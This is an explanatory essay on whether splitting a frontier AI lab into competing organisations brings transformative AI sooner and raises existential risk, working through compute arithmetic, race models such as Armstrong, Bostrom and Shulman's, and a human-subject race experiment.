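# Does splitting a frontier AI lab into competing organisations bring transformative AI sooner and raise existential risk?

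## What is a lab split, and why might it raise risk?

A lab split is the division of one leading AI developer into two or more competing organisations. The best-known example is Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. People who think about the dangers of advanced AI often worry that colleagues who used to pool their work will rush to beat each other, and that the technology will then arrive before anyone knows how to make it safe. Serious replies include that a divided lab may get less done and that a competitor might have emerged anyway.

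### The terms of the debate

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. California law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous year. The department has to reassess these definitions every year, and the computing threshold already seems unreliable. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude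 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, 2026). Capability is therefore a better test of whether a lab is at the frontier, though it is harder to measure.

Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. The term is defined by the AI's effects, not by how it works or whether it resembles a human mind. Two related terms are defined by ability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, and superintelligence means one that surpasses people across a broad range of tasks.

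Timelines are estimates of when transformative AI will arrive. An estimate can change without the arrival date changing, but when people say that an event "shortens timelines", they usually mean that it brings the date closer. *AI acceleration from a safety perspective*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses "acceleration" in this sense, for anything that speeds up AI development.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans over the next decade, but rated the risk from current models as low (The Standard, *'They're playing with our lives'*, 2026).

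A lab can move people between capabilities work, which makes models able to do more, and safety work, which makes them less likely to cause harm. In late 2026 Anthropic shifted dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, monitoring and safeguards teams, with more than 100 others to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

Safety research and capabilities research are harder to separate than a staff list suggests. *AI acceleration from a safety perspective* points out that a researcher trying to align a model (make its goals match those of people) may accidentally discover a more efficient way to train any model. Labs also classify their own research. Anthropic, for example, has adopted a rule against using a new frontier model for capabilities research in the first 14 days after training, with an exemption for safety work. Tech Trenches'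 blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026) objects that the company itself decides which work counts as safety. Any claim that safety research is neglected compares the amounts of the two, so it depends on how the work is classified.

Outside safety research is safety work by people in universities, non-profits and government institutes who are not employed by a frontier lab.

### Three ways to split a lab

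Most departures are small. In August 2026 four senior Google researchers, including Sanjay Ghemawat, left to start Discovery Loop, a company that aims to speed up scientific research with AI, as Kumar (2026) reported in *Four top Google AI researchers form new startup*. Such ventures are now called "neolabs". Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites The Economist's count of 29 in two years, with $23 billion raised between them. Two of the best known are Safe Superintelligence, started by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Thinking Machines Lab, started by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati.

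When a few people leave a lab (the parent lab) to found another (the break-off lab), the parent lab keeps nearly all of its staff and computers and can hire replacements. The break-off lab starts with investors' money and may never reach the frontier, or may not try to. Fewer than 35% of the neolabs in The Economist's count had released a commercial product. The departure becomes a lab split only if the break-off lab ends up competing with the parent lab.

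Losing a whole team and its leaders is different from losing individual employees. Anthropic's founders included OpenAI's vice president of research, Dario Amodei, its vice president of safety and policy, Daniela Amodei, and several colleagues listed in Contrary Research's profile of the company. A group like that already knows how to work together and how to build a frontier model. The parent lab loses experience it cannot replace quickly, and the new lab can become a serious rival within a few years.

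Finally, an authority could break a company up. The nearest recent case is Google, which owns a frontier lab, although the lawsuits concerned other parts of its business. Two US federal judges found that Google held illegal monopolies, one in search and the other in advertising technology, but neither ordered a break-up, as Hendrix (2026) recounts in *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*. One of Hendrix's guests, the Princeton lawyer Mihir Kshirsagar, partly blamed the government's side, because the enforcers had not assembled the engineering expertise to answer Google's argument that separating its infrastructure was next to impossible.

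A forced break-up of a frontier lab would differ from a walkout in two ways that matter to the argument about risk. The authority ordering the break-up would decide how to divide the lab's data centres and staff, so the split would at first add no resources to the field, whereas founders who walk out usually bring in new money. The authority would also want the halves to compete, while founders often give other reasons for leaving. Safe Superintelligence, for example, has promised to keep safety ahead of capabilities.

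### The argument and five replies

On 16 March 2023 tchauvin, a user of LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, posted a question whose title begins *Is there an analysis of the common consideration that splitting an AI lab into two*. The post drew little attention, scoring four points, but it concisely states a view that its author described as already common. The author gave the founding of Anthropic as an example and asked about splits in general.

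The argument is that two groups that used to cooperate would compete after a split. They would rush towards transformative AI and bring it sooner, but safety work outside the labs would not speed up to match. The rush would also lead both labs to neglect their own safety work relative to their capabilities work.

Both effects start from competitive pressure, which the labs acknowledge. In July 2026 the leading labs signed a statement that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* (2026). The statement is evidence of pressure among existing labs, but it doesn't show how much of that pressure comes from any one split.

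tchauvin then listed five considerations on the other side.

Labs may compete on safety as well as capabilities, to prepare for regulation they expect or to attract talented people who care about safety. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "Race to the Top" and has made it central to how the company describes itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice won them over. He writes that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterwards. He also grants that commercial competition drives a very real race to the bottom.

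Splitting a lab may lower productivity. If everyone at a lab worked alone, total output would fall, so at some point division must reduce output more than rivalry raises it. Where that point lies depends on the company and on how it splits.

Competition may help engineering more than discovery. tchauvin's intuition is that a competitive mindset speeds up straightforward engineering, above all scaling (building larger models with more data and computing power), but slows the lucky discoveries that lead to a new and more powerful kind of AI. On this view, a split brings transformative AI sooner if scaling alone is enough to reach it, but could delay it if the field still needs a breakthrough. Some progress is hard to classify, though. McCandlish attributes many recent gains to better algorithms as well as to more computing power, and an algorithm can improve through patient engineering or through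 a surprising idea.

Some competitor to OpenAI may have been bound to appear. If so, the effect of the split depends on how the break-off lab compares with the competitor that would otherwise have emerged. If the break-off lab does more safety work per unit of capabilities work than that competitor would have, the split was an improvement, except that, as tchauvin notes, it brought a rival sooner.

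Finally, rivalry may end open publication sooner. When competing labs stop disclosing how their models work, other developers slow down. Such secrecy is now normal. When Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's figures for pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training, he noted that labs rarely share such data (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). IT之家 reports that labs also usually keep the amount of computing power behind each model secret for competitive reasons. The effect on risk could go either way, since secrecy that slows other developers may also deprive outside safety researchers of information they need.

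tchauvin expected that existing empirical research could help with two of the five, productivity and the contrast between engineering and discovery. The post offers no estimate of how large any of the effects might be, and the size matters a good deal. A split that brings transformative AI forward by three weeks is a very different event from one that brings it forward by three years.

### The argument as a chain of claims

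What looks like one argument contains at least four claims:

1. Earlier arrival: because of the split, transformative AI comes sooner.
2. Less safety per lab: each lab does less safety work relative to its capabilities work than the undivided lab would have done.
3. Less outside knowledge: when transformative AI arrives, outside researchers know less about how to make it safe than they would have known without the split.
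4. More risk: as a result, an existential catastrophe is more likely.

As an invented example, suppose that outside researchers add r = 1 unit of useful knowledge a year and that transformative AI is T = 10 years away. By the time it arrives, they will have added K = r × T = 10 units. If a split cuts T to 8, K falls to 8 even though nobody outside the labs has done anything differently. Outside research would have to go 25% faster to make up the loss. This is why tchauvin remarks that outside work does not speed up correspondingly. It could speed up by less than 25%, and K would still be lower than without the split.

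The same arithmetic applies inside the labs. An undivided lab with 1,000 researchers, 200 of them on safety, would do 2,000 person-years of safety work over ten years. If it split into two labs of 500, each with 100 researchers on safety, and transformative AI arrived after eight years instead, the total would fall to 1,600 person-years. If the labs did not share their findings, each would have only its own 800 to draw on. Neither would have neglected safety in tchauvin's sense, because the ratio of safety work to capabilities work would not have changed, but the earlier arrival would still have reduced the amount of safety work. To get back to 2,000 person-years, the labs would have to raise the share of researchers on safety from 20% to 25%.

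A split could shorten timelines without raising risk. The two labs might rush and yet devote a larger share of their effort to safety, because customers, recruits or regulators reward it. Amodei describes something close to this when he writes that his approach works best for a company in the lead, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* observes that faster American development could also reduce racing with China, because a country with a longer lead can slow down later. A split could have the same effect if it sped up American labs but not Chinese ones.

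A split could also raise risk without shortening timelines. If dividing the lab slows progress exactly as much as rivalry speeds it up, transformative AI arrives when it would have anyway, and outside researchers lose no time. But competition may have led each lab to skip tests that the undivided lab would have run. Two organisations, rather than one, would also be in a position to make a catastrophic mistake.

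Whether earlier arrival also leaves outsiders knowing less depends on what safety research needs most. If it mainly needs calendar time, because ideas have to mature and people have to train, then each lost year sets it back. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, holds that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI helping the research (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). If safety research mainly needs access to advanced models, then getting those models sooner allows some of the research to happen sooner too, and outsiders lose less, provided the labs give them access.

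The claim about risk needs more support than the other three. Someone could accept that a split brought transformative AI closer, thinned out safety work at both labs and left outsiders with less time, and still deny that it raised the risk, arguing that a more reckless rival would otherwise have taken the break-off lab's place. Measurements of the existing labs cannot settle the question alone, because it depends on what would have happened without the split.

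## Would two smaller labs get there sooner than one?

People who claim that a split brings transformative AI sooner usually argue that rivals hurry. But a split also changes the resources each lab has, which could move the date even if nobody hurried. The date that matters is when the first lab gets there. If an undivided lab would have taken 18 months, and the two labs that replace it take 17 and 40, the split brings transformative AI forward by a month.

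### What a split divides, duplicates and adds

A lab needs compute (chips, and the data centres and electricity to run them), staff and data. Splitting a lab divides its compute, since a chip cannot work for both labs at the same time. It also divides staff time, but both labs can start with much of the original lab's knowledge, because the researchers who leave and those who stay all remember how it trained its last model. Both labs can collect public text from the web, but records of how customers use the parent lab's models would normally stay with the parent.

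Splitting a lab in two doubles some costs, because each new lab has to train its own models, run its own experiments and build its own software for managing large clusters of chips. According to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and only 27% of that went on running models for paying use. The remaining $6.5 billion or so went on training, research, free users and the like. A lab with fewer free users spends less on them, but it still has to pay for a whole training run if it wants a frontier model, however few customers it has.

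However, a break-off lab can attract resources the parent would never have had. Some investors missed their chance to back the parent, a cloud company may want its own lab to supply, and some researchers would refuse to work for the parent. Anthropic shows how large the new money can be. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that the company spent $433 million on compute in 2023, two years after its founding, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate it would spend nearly $40 billion a year, not far below the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing power.

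Anthropic's spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold (You). If compute grew at the same rates, the faster-growing lab would catch up from half its rival's compute in about two years and five months.

Customers paid for only part of this. Anthropic's "optimistic" projection for 2025, which Epoch AI uses in its breakdown of company spending, was a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion. Outside funding would therefore have had to cover more than half of the running costs. UA.News reported that the company's stock market listing raised another $81.3 billion in November 2026.

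Not all of that money is new to the field, because some of the investors would have put theirs into OpenAI or another lab if Anthropic had not existed. If the break-off lab outbids its parent for the same chips, the parent slows down. But Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably lies outside the frontier labs, so a new lab can take much of what it needs from other users. Financing is also unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more frontier compute, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), which uses Anthropic's building programme as a test case.

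### A worked example

A formula in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the time a lab loses if it loses half its compute. The paper, by an economist at Texas A&M University, studies how hard rival labs race, but the formula does not model rivalry. The formula covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

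In Gan's model, a lab's rate of progress is its research productivity multiplied by its research compute raised to a power, ε. Gan sets ε at 0.5, so a lab needs four times the compute to progress twice as fast. Compute doubles every six months, so research capacity doubles every twelve. A lab that puts half its compute into capabilities research finishes in 18 months.

To get from there to an arrival date, Gan adds up the research a lab does over time. Every lab has to accumulate the same total to reach the end, whether it does so quickly or slowly. Setting the total for a slower lab equal to the total for the 18-month lab gives

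e^(γT) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε × (e^(γT₀) − 1)

Here T is the slower lab's arrival time in months and T₀ is 18. The slower lab puts a share x of compute into research, and the reference lab puts in a share x₀. The growth rate of research capacity, γ, is ln 2/12 a month.

Gan uses the formula for a lab that cuts its research share from 50% to 25%. It works equally well for a lab that keeps its share and loses half its chips, because only the product of the two, the amount of compute doing research, affects the pace. The calculation runs as follows:

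1. Over 18 months, research capacity grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or 2.83. Subtracting 1 leaves 1.83.
2. With half the research compute, the ratio x₀/x is in effect 2, and its square root is 1.41. Multiplying 1.83 by 1.41 gives 2.59.
3. Adding 1 gives 3.59. Research capacity takes 22.1 months to grow by that factor, so the lab arrives after 22.1 months.

Losing half the compute therefore costs about four months. That may seem surprisingly little, but compute in this model doubles every six months, so a lab with half as much is only six months behind on the growth curve. It cannot lose more than six months, and it loses less because it makes some progress during those six. The same formula gives these dates for other amounts:

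| Compute compared with the undivided lab | Months to arrival |
|---|---|
| Twice as much | 14.4 |
| The same | 18.0 |
| 80% | 19.3 |
| 50% | 22.1 |
| 20% | 28.2 |

An authority that cut a lab in half would delay the first arrival of transformative AI by four months. If it left one part with 80% of the chips, the delay would be little more than a month. If staff instead walk out to start a new lab, the parent keeps its chips, so on this arithmetic it loses no time. If the new lab raises enough money to match the undivided lab's compute, it loses no time either, and with more money it would be faster than the undivided lab would have been.

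All these inputs are illustrative, as Gan says, and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, not from a measurement. The choice of ε has a fairly small effect. If progress rose in direct proportion to compute (ε = 1), half the compute would mean 23.4 months, and with ε at 0.25 it would mean 20.6. The starting point matters more. The formula starts both labs at the same level of capability, which suits a break-up in which each part keeps a copy of the models. Founders who leave to start a new lab first have to assemble the compute and train a model, which could take a year or more.

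Gan also leaves out luck, giving each lab a fixed arrival date as if progress meant working through a known amount of research. That is a fair description of scaling up a method that already works. But suppose transformative AI depends on a single discovery, which the undivided lab has the same chance of making every month and would make after 24 months on average. If that chance grows with the square root of compute, a lab with half the compute would need 34 months on average. With two such labs trying independently, the first success would come after 17 months on average. Division would speed up the discovery because smaller labs have a higher chance of making it per chip.

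This arithmetic suggests the opposite of tchauvin's hunch that a split slows discovery, though the hunch was about the mindset of competitors rather than independent attempts. An undivided lab could get the same benefit by giving half its chips to each of two teams and leaving them alone, so a split helps only to the extent that managers would not have done so.

### Is compute or know-how the bottleneck?

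These calculations assume that labs differ only in compute. If AI progress is limited instead by knowledge of how to use the chips, a split looks much more dangerous, because both labs keep that scarce knowledge and only the chips, which are plentiful, are divided.

In November 2023, when OpenAI seemed about to break apart, a commenter on an online forum argued that the company must have had insights that others lacked, because any company with enough cash could buy compute, yet OpenAI's GPT-4 was still the best model. The commenter thought a break-up would put more people to work on those insights and use up OpenAI's lead, which might otherwise have left time for safety work. It might also give the insights to a company with fewer scruples. The commenter accepted that OpenAI's success might depend on keeping its key people together, but thought they would probably move as a group.

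Another participant replied that GPT-4 had also used more training compute than any other model, so compute alone could explain its lead. Someone else then pointed to Falcon-180B, which was much worse than Anthropic's Claude 2 despite having used about as much compute, by Epoch AI's estimate.

The labs have since released better evidence, and it favours know-how. In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives some of the figures behind this. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining loss, but their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index rose from 130 to 133 to 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had similar losses, about 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either, 0.876, but scored only 137.

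The stronger models' advantage came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for getting tasks right. That stage also uses compute, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of know-how. But it does show that the lab with the best-pretrained model does not necessarily have the most capable one.

Kaplan nevertheless regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The two statements are compatible because finding better algorithms also takes compute. A 2026 forum post, *My picture of the present in AI*, guesses that algorithmic progress makes up 60% to 80% of all AI progress, and notes that it requires compute for experiments as well as researchers' time. A lab short of chips therefore finds fewer algorithmic improvements.

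A breakaway lab may also gain less from the improvements its founders bring with them. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithms help substantially only at large scale. One example is mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model processes each piece of text. With invented numbers, the design might make a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and one 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. Engineers who left a frontier lab knowing that design would find it almost useless until they had raised the money for a large cluster.

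The value of know-how can be roughly measured in compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient every year. At that rate, knowing what the rest of the field will discover over the next four and a half months is worth as much as doubling one's compute. Founders who learned nothing new for a year after leaving would need about six times as much compute as their former colleagues to get the same result.

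Know-how may now be going out of date faster than that. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and the companies that build them, investigated Anthropic's research in October 2026. thezvi quotes its estimate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*: the capability scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed most of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though with much uncertainty.

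OpenAI's figures support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the previous four years. Either larger training runs or better methods could explain such a drop.

If models running on a lab's chips do more and more of its research, founders who leave cannot take that growing share of its research capacity with them. A walkout would then matter less than it did when Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. A forced break-up that divided the chips would matter more, because it would also divide the capacity to run those models.

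### Where the know-how goes after a split

When a lab splits, its know-how spreads. The two groups then stop sharing their findings, and if each makes half of the later discoveries, both end up knowing less than the undivided lab would have.

Anthropic's cuts to a METR report show how strictly labs guard their methods. METR had submitted a report of about 100 pages. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that Anthropic described the cuts as aimed at information that "could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish said that the material was commercially sensitive and that publishing it might have given others a "roadmap" for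 going faster, which would have made the risks worse.

The second reason would apply even to a company that did not care about profit, so rivalry does not explain all of the secrecy. Labs also sometimes disclose information despite rivalry. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models in November 2026, which prompted Kaplan to publish Anthropic's. McCandlish disclosed the Claude compute figures even though, as IT之家 reports, he expected this to put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage. Other labs can learn from these figures how fast OpenAI and Anthropic are moving, but not how to move as fast themselves.

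Labs still learn each other's secrets, and Chinese labs offer some evidence of how quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from them. One way they learn is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They can also adopt efficiency gains that American labs have already proved, or buy the same training material more cheaply. Other ideas spread through spies, researchers' blog posts and San Francisco house parties.

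These figures are for labs with fewer chips than their American rivals, so they reflect the lack of chips as well as the spread of know-how. A well-funded break-off lab, located near its parent and with friends still working there, would probably catch up sooner. Still, if a determined outsider can get within about seven months of the leaders without hiring away any of their teams, then the knowledge founders take with them puts their new lab months, rather than many years, ahead of other newcomers. Leaks also weaken the effect of secrecy, because each lab soon learns much of what the other has found.

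The forum argument has another limit. Spreading OpenAI's insights to a second lab would have made that lab better, but it would have brought transformative AI closer only if the second lab overtook the first or came up with ideas that the first went on to use. A follower that stays six months behind increases the number of labs with dangerous models but does not change when the first such model arrives.

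### A merger meant to speed things up

In April 2023 Google merged two of the world's strongest AI research groups, its own Google Brain in the United States and DeepMind in London, which it also owned. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, became head of the combined group, Google DeepMind. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that one focused team with Google's computing power behind it would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Hassabis told staff much the same, according to the announcement from Google DeepMind (2023), and added that the changes would help the company develop more capable systems safely. Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as Google's latest attempt to avoid falling behind in the AI race.

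The two groups had been rivals inside Google, as The Next Web noted. Google in effect had two separate teams, each with its own approach, which is the arrangement that does best when progress depends on a lucky discovery. It merged them when the industry was scaling up methods that already worked, and a second large training run added expense but little progress. Google had the most to lose from a wrong answer, and it evidently thought that one large lab would reach transformative AI sooner than two smaller ones.

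Their judgement shows what they expected, but it is hard to tell whether they were right. Google DeepMind did stay at the frontier. According to Epoch AI, it had between about 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents of compute at the end of 2025 (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a common unit), close to OpenAI's level. But Google was also spending heavily on chips in those years, and nobody can observe how Brain and DeepMind would have done with the same chips and separate managers.

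The merger is also a poor guide to walkouts. Google owned both Brain and DeepMind before and after it, so joining them drove away no outside investors, and keeping them apart would have attracted none. The merger is therefore evidence about the effect of dividing a fixed amount of resources, as an authority would do by breaking up a lab.

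## What does the basic race model say when one team becomes two?

Besides dividing a lab's resources, a split may lead former colleagues to take more risk to beat each other. Researchers study this choice with race models, which are mathematical models of developers who gain by finishing first and can go faster by spending less on safety. A lot of later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

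### How the model works

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winning team's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

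For example, a team with a capability of 0.9 that takes complete precautions (a safety level of 1) scores −0.1. A team with a capability of 0.5 can beat it by choosing a safety level of 0.5, which gives a score of 0, but its AI then has a 50% chance of causing a disaster.

The maximum ability, μ, determines how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to any team's score. That is often too little to overtake a stronger team when μ is 4, but when μ is 0.5, a team with no ability and no precautions beats even the most able team that takes full precautions.

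A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity can be personal, but Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) point out in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that it can also be high because the winner gains a large advantage over the loser.

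### Splitting one team into two

The simplest version leaves every team ignorant of all capabilities, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Since all the teams are in the same position, they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. To find the equilibrium, the level from which no team gains by departing alone, suppose that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

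1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
2. Winning is worth s to the team, and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e). The difference is se, so the team expects to gain εse/μ.
3. It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. It expects to lose ε/n.

At the equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives

s = μ/(en)

with a cap at 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

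The formula doesn't cover a single team, which takes complete precautions because it has nobody to beat. With μ at 1, splitting that team into two bitter rivals (enmity e = 1) raises the risk from zero to 50%, and a third team would raise it to 67%. If enmity is only 0.5, the risk is still zero with two teams and 33% with three. The formula contains e and the number of teams, n, only as a product, so halving the enmity between the pieces of a split lab exactly makes up for doubling their number.

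The single team's risk is zero only because Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team knows how to make its AI completely safe and will do so unless a rival tempts it not to. Under that assumption, splitting a lone lab could not reduce the risk. But a real undivided lab might cause a disaster through ignorance. In *A model of AI development*, an online discussion of the report, one participant worried mainly that developers would not understand which precautions they needed. The 50% is best read as the risk that rivalry adds to any that already existed.

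### What former colleagues know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. In their "private information" case, each team knows its own capability but nobody else's. In the "public information" case, all the capabilities are common knowledge. With μ = 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No information | Private | Public |
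|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Three teams, e = 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Three teams, e = 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |

The safe outcome for two mildly hostile teams disappears as soon as they learn how capable they are.

The model's public-information case is the most relevant to a lab that has just split. The people who leave and the people who stay have seen the same experiments and know who is good at what, so each side can estimate the other's progress far better than an outsider could, at least for the first few months.

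In that case the risk depends on the gap between the top two teams, Δ. Suppose the leader's safety level is s. The second team would have to cut its own safety level to s − Δ to draw level, so winning would be worth s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). It stays careful as long as letting the leader win is worth at least as much as winning, which is true when s is no higher than Δ/e. The highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to cut safety and catch up is therefore Δ/e.

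If the leader is ahead by 0.4 and enmity is 1, its safety level is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. At an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls to 20%. But two equal halves have no gap, so neither takes any precautions, and disaster is certain at any enmity above zero. The averages in the table don't show this because they cover pairs of teams whose capabilities were drawn independently at random, whereas a lab that splits in half produces two similar teams.

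By this reasoning, a forced break-up into equal parts would be dangerous immediately. If staff left to found a new lab, the split would be safer at first, because the founders would have few chips and the parent lab would know it was far ahead. The danger would grow as the new lab caught up. For OpenAI and Anthropic, it would peak when their computing budgets converged, rather than in the year Anthropic's founders left.

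Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the most helpful way to change the number of teams was to encourage groups to merge. They wrote that dividing teams would be useful only in very specific situations, and that somebody would have to ensure that the new teams "did not recall each other's capabilities". People who have just left a lab can hardly meet that condition.

More teams can lower the risk when information is private and ability matters much more than cutting corners. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk is about 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams cut corners here, because strong ones expect to win anyway. With two teams, the winner has cut corners 14% of the time, and its AI then has a 33% chance of causing a disaster on average. With five teams, the winner has cut corners 24% of the time, but the average chance of disaster is only 17%, because the best of five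 weak teams is usually almost strong enough to be careful.

This exception is narrow. In the same formula, the risk is 3.1% with three teams and 6.4% with six, so adding teams soon stops helping. A single team would still run no risk, so a split could help only if the lab already had rivals. If the five teams knew each other's capabilities, the risk would be 27%, compared with 12% for two teams.

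### Races that depend partly on luck

In the original model the smallest lead guarantees victory, which is why two equal teams give up all their precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck play a part. They write k for a team's capability minus its safety, and set team i's chance of beating team j at

e^(mkᵢ) / (e^(mkᵢ) + e^(mkⱼ))

where e is the base of natural logarithms rather than enmity. The new quantity, m, is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the winner is a matter of pure chance, and as m grows without limit the race turns into the original one. The model is about two states developing a military technology, but nothing in the mathematics depends on that.

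For two teams that know they are equal, these assumptions lead to a safety level of 2 divided by m times the enmity, again with a cap at 1. The results are less extreme than before:

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Risk, enmity 0.5 | Risk, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 65% | 33% | 67% |
| 20 | 88% | 80% | 90% |
| No luck | 100% | 100% | 100% |

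When luck matters a lot, cutting corners helps a team so little that even hostile, evenly matched rivals remain careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect luck to matter more when developers are still searching through many ideas for one that works than when they are improving an existing technology. A split would therefore be more dangerous if labs can reach transformative AI by scaling up what they have than if they still need a breakthrough.

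Luck also affects whether rivals are safer knowing about each other. Armstrong and colleagues found that public information is usually more dangerous than private information when enmity is high. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this holds only in decisive races. With μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous when m is above 6 and safer when it is below. Teams that discover they are far apart compete less, while teams that discover they are close cut more corners. The first effect outweighs the second when luck matters more. If a lab has just split into equal parts, only the harmful effect applies, because the parts already know they are close.

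Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with examples from the Cold War. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The United States hurried to build its own, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Secrecy made matters worse here because the gap was large and the country that was ahead thought it was behind. By contrast, the launch of the Sputnik satellite publicly showed the Americans that a close rival had beaten them, and they launched their own satellite four months later. These cases make the mechanism plausible but don't test it. The missile figures, for example, measure how many weapons each side built rather than how carefully it built them.

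Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise work by Stafford and others as finding that a larger gap between leader and laggard lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. If bitter laggards are less patient, the early years after a hostile walkout may be less safe than the original model implies.

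### An experiment with human players

The models assume that people calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how real people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online, 340 of whom finished, and matched them in pairs. Each player ran an imaginary company and each round chose between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development.

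A Safe choice moved the company forward by 1 step and an Unsafe choice by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more in each round. Against a Safe opponent, it paid 2.4 units while Safe paid 1, and against an Unsafe opponent, it paid 2 while Safe paid 0.6. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last, so players never knew when the race would end. The player in front then won 100 units, worth £2, but might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

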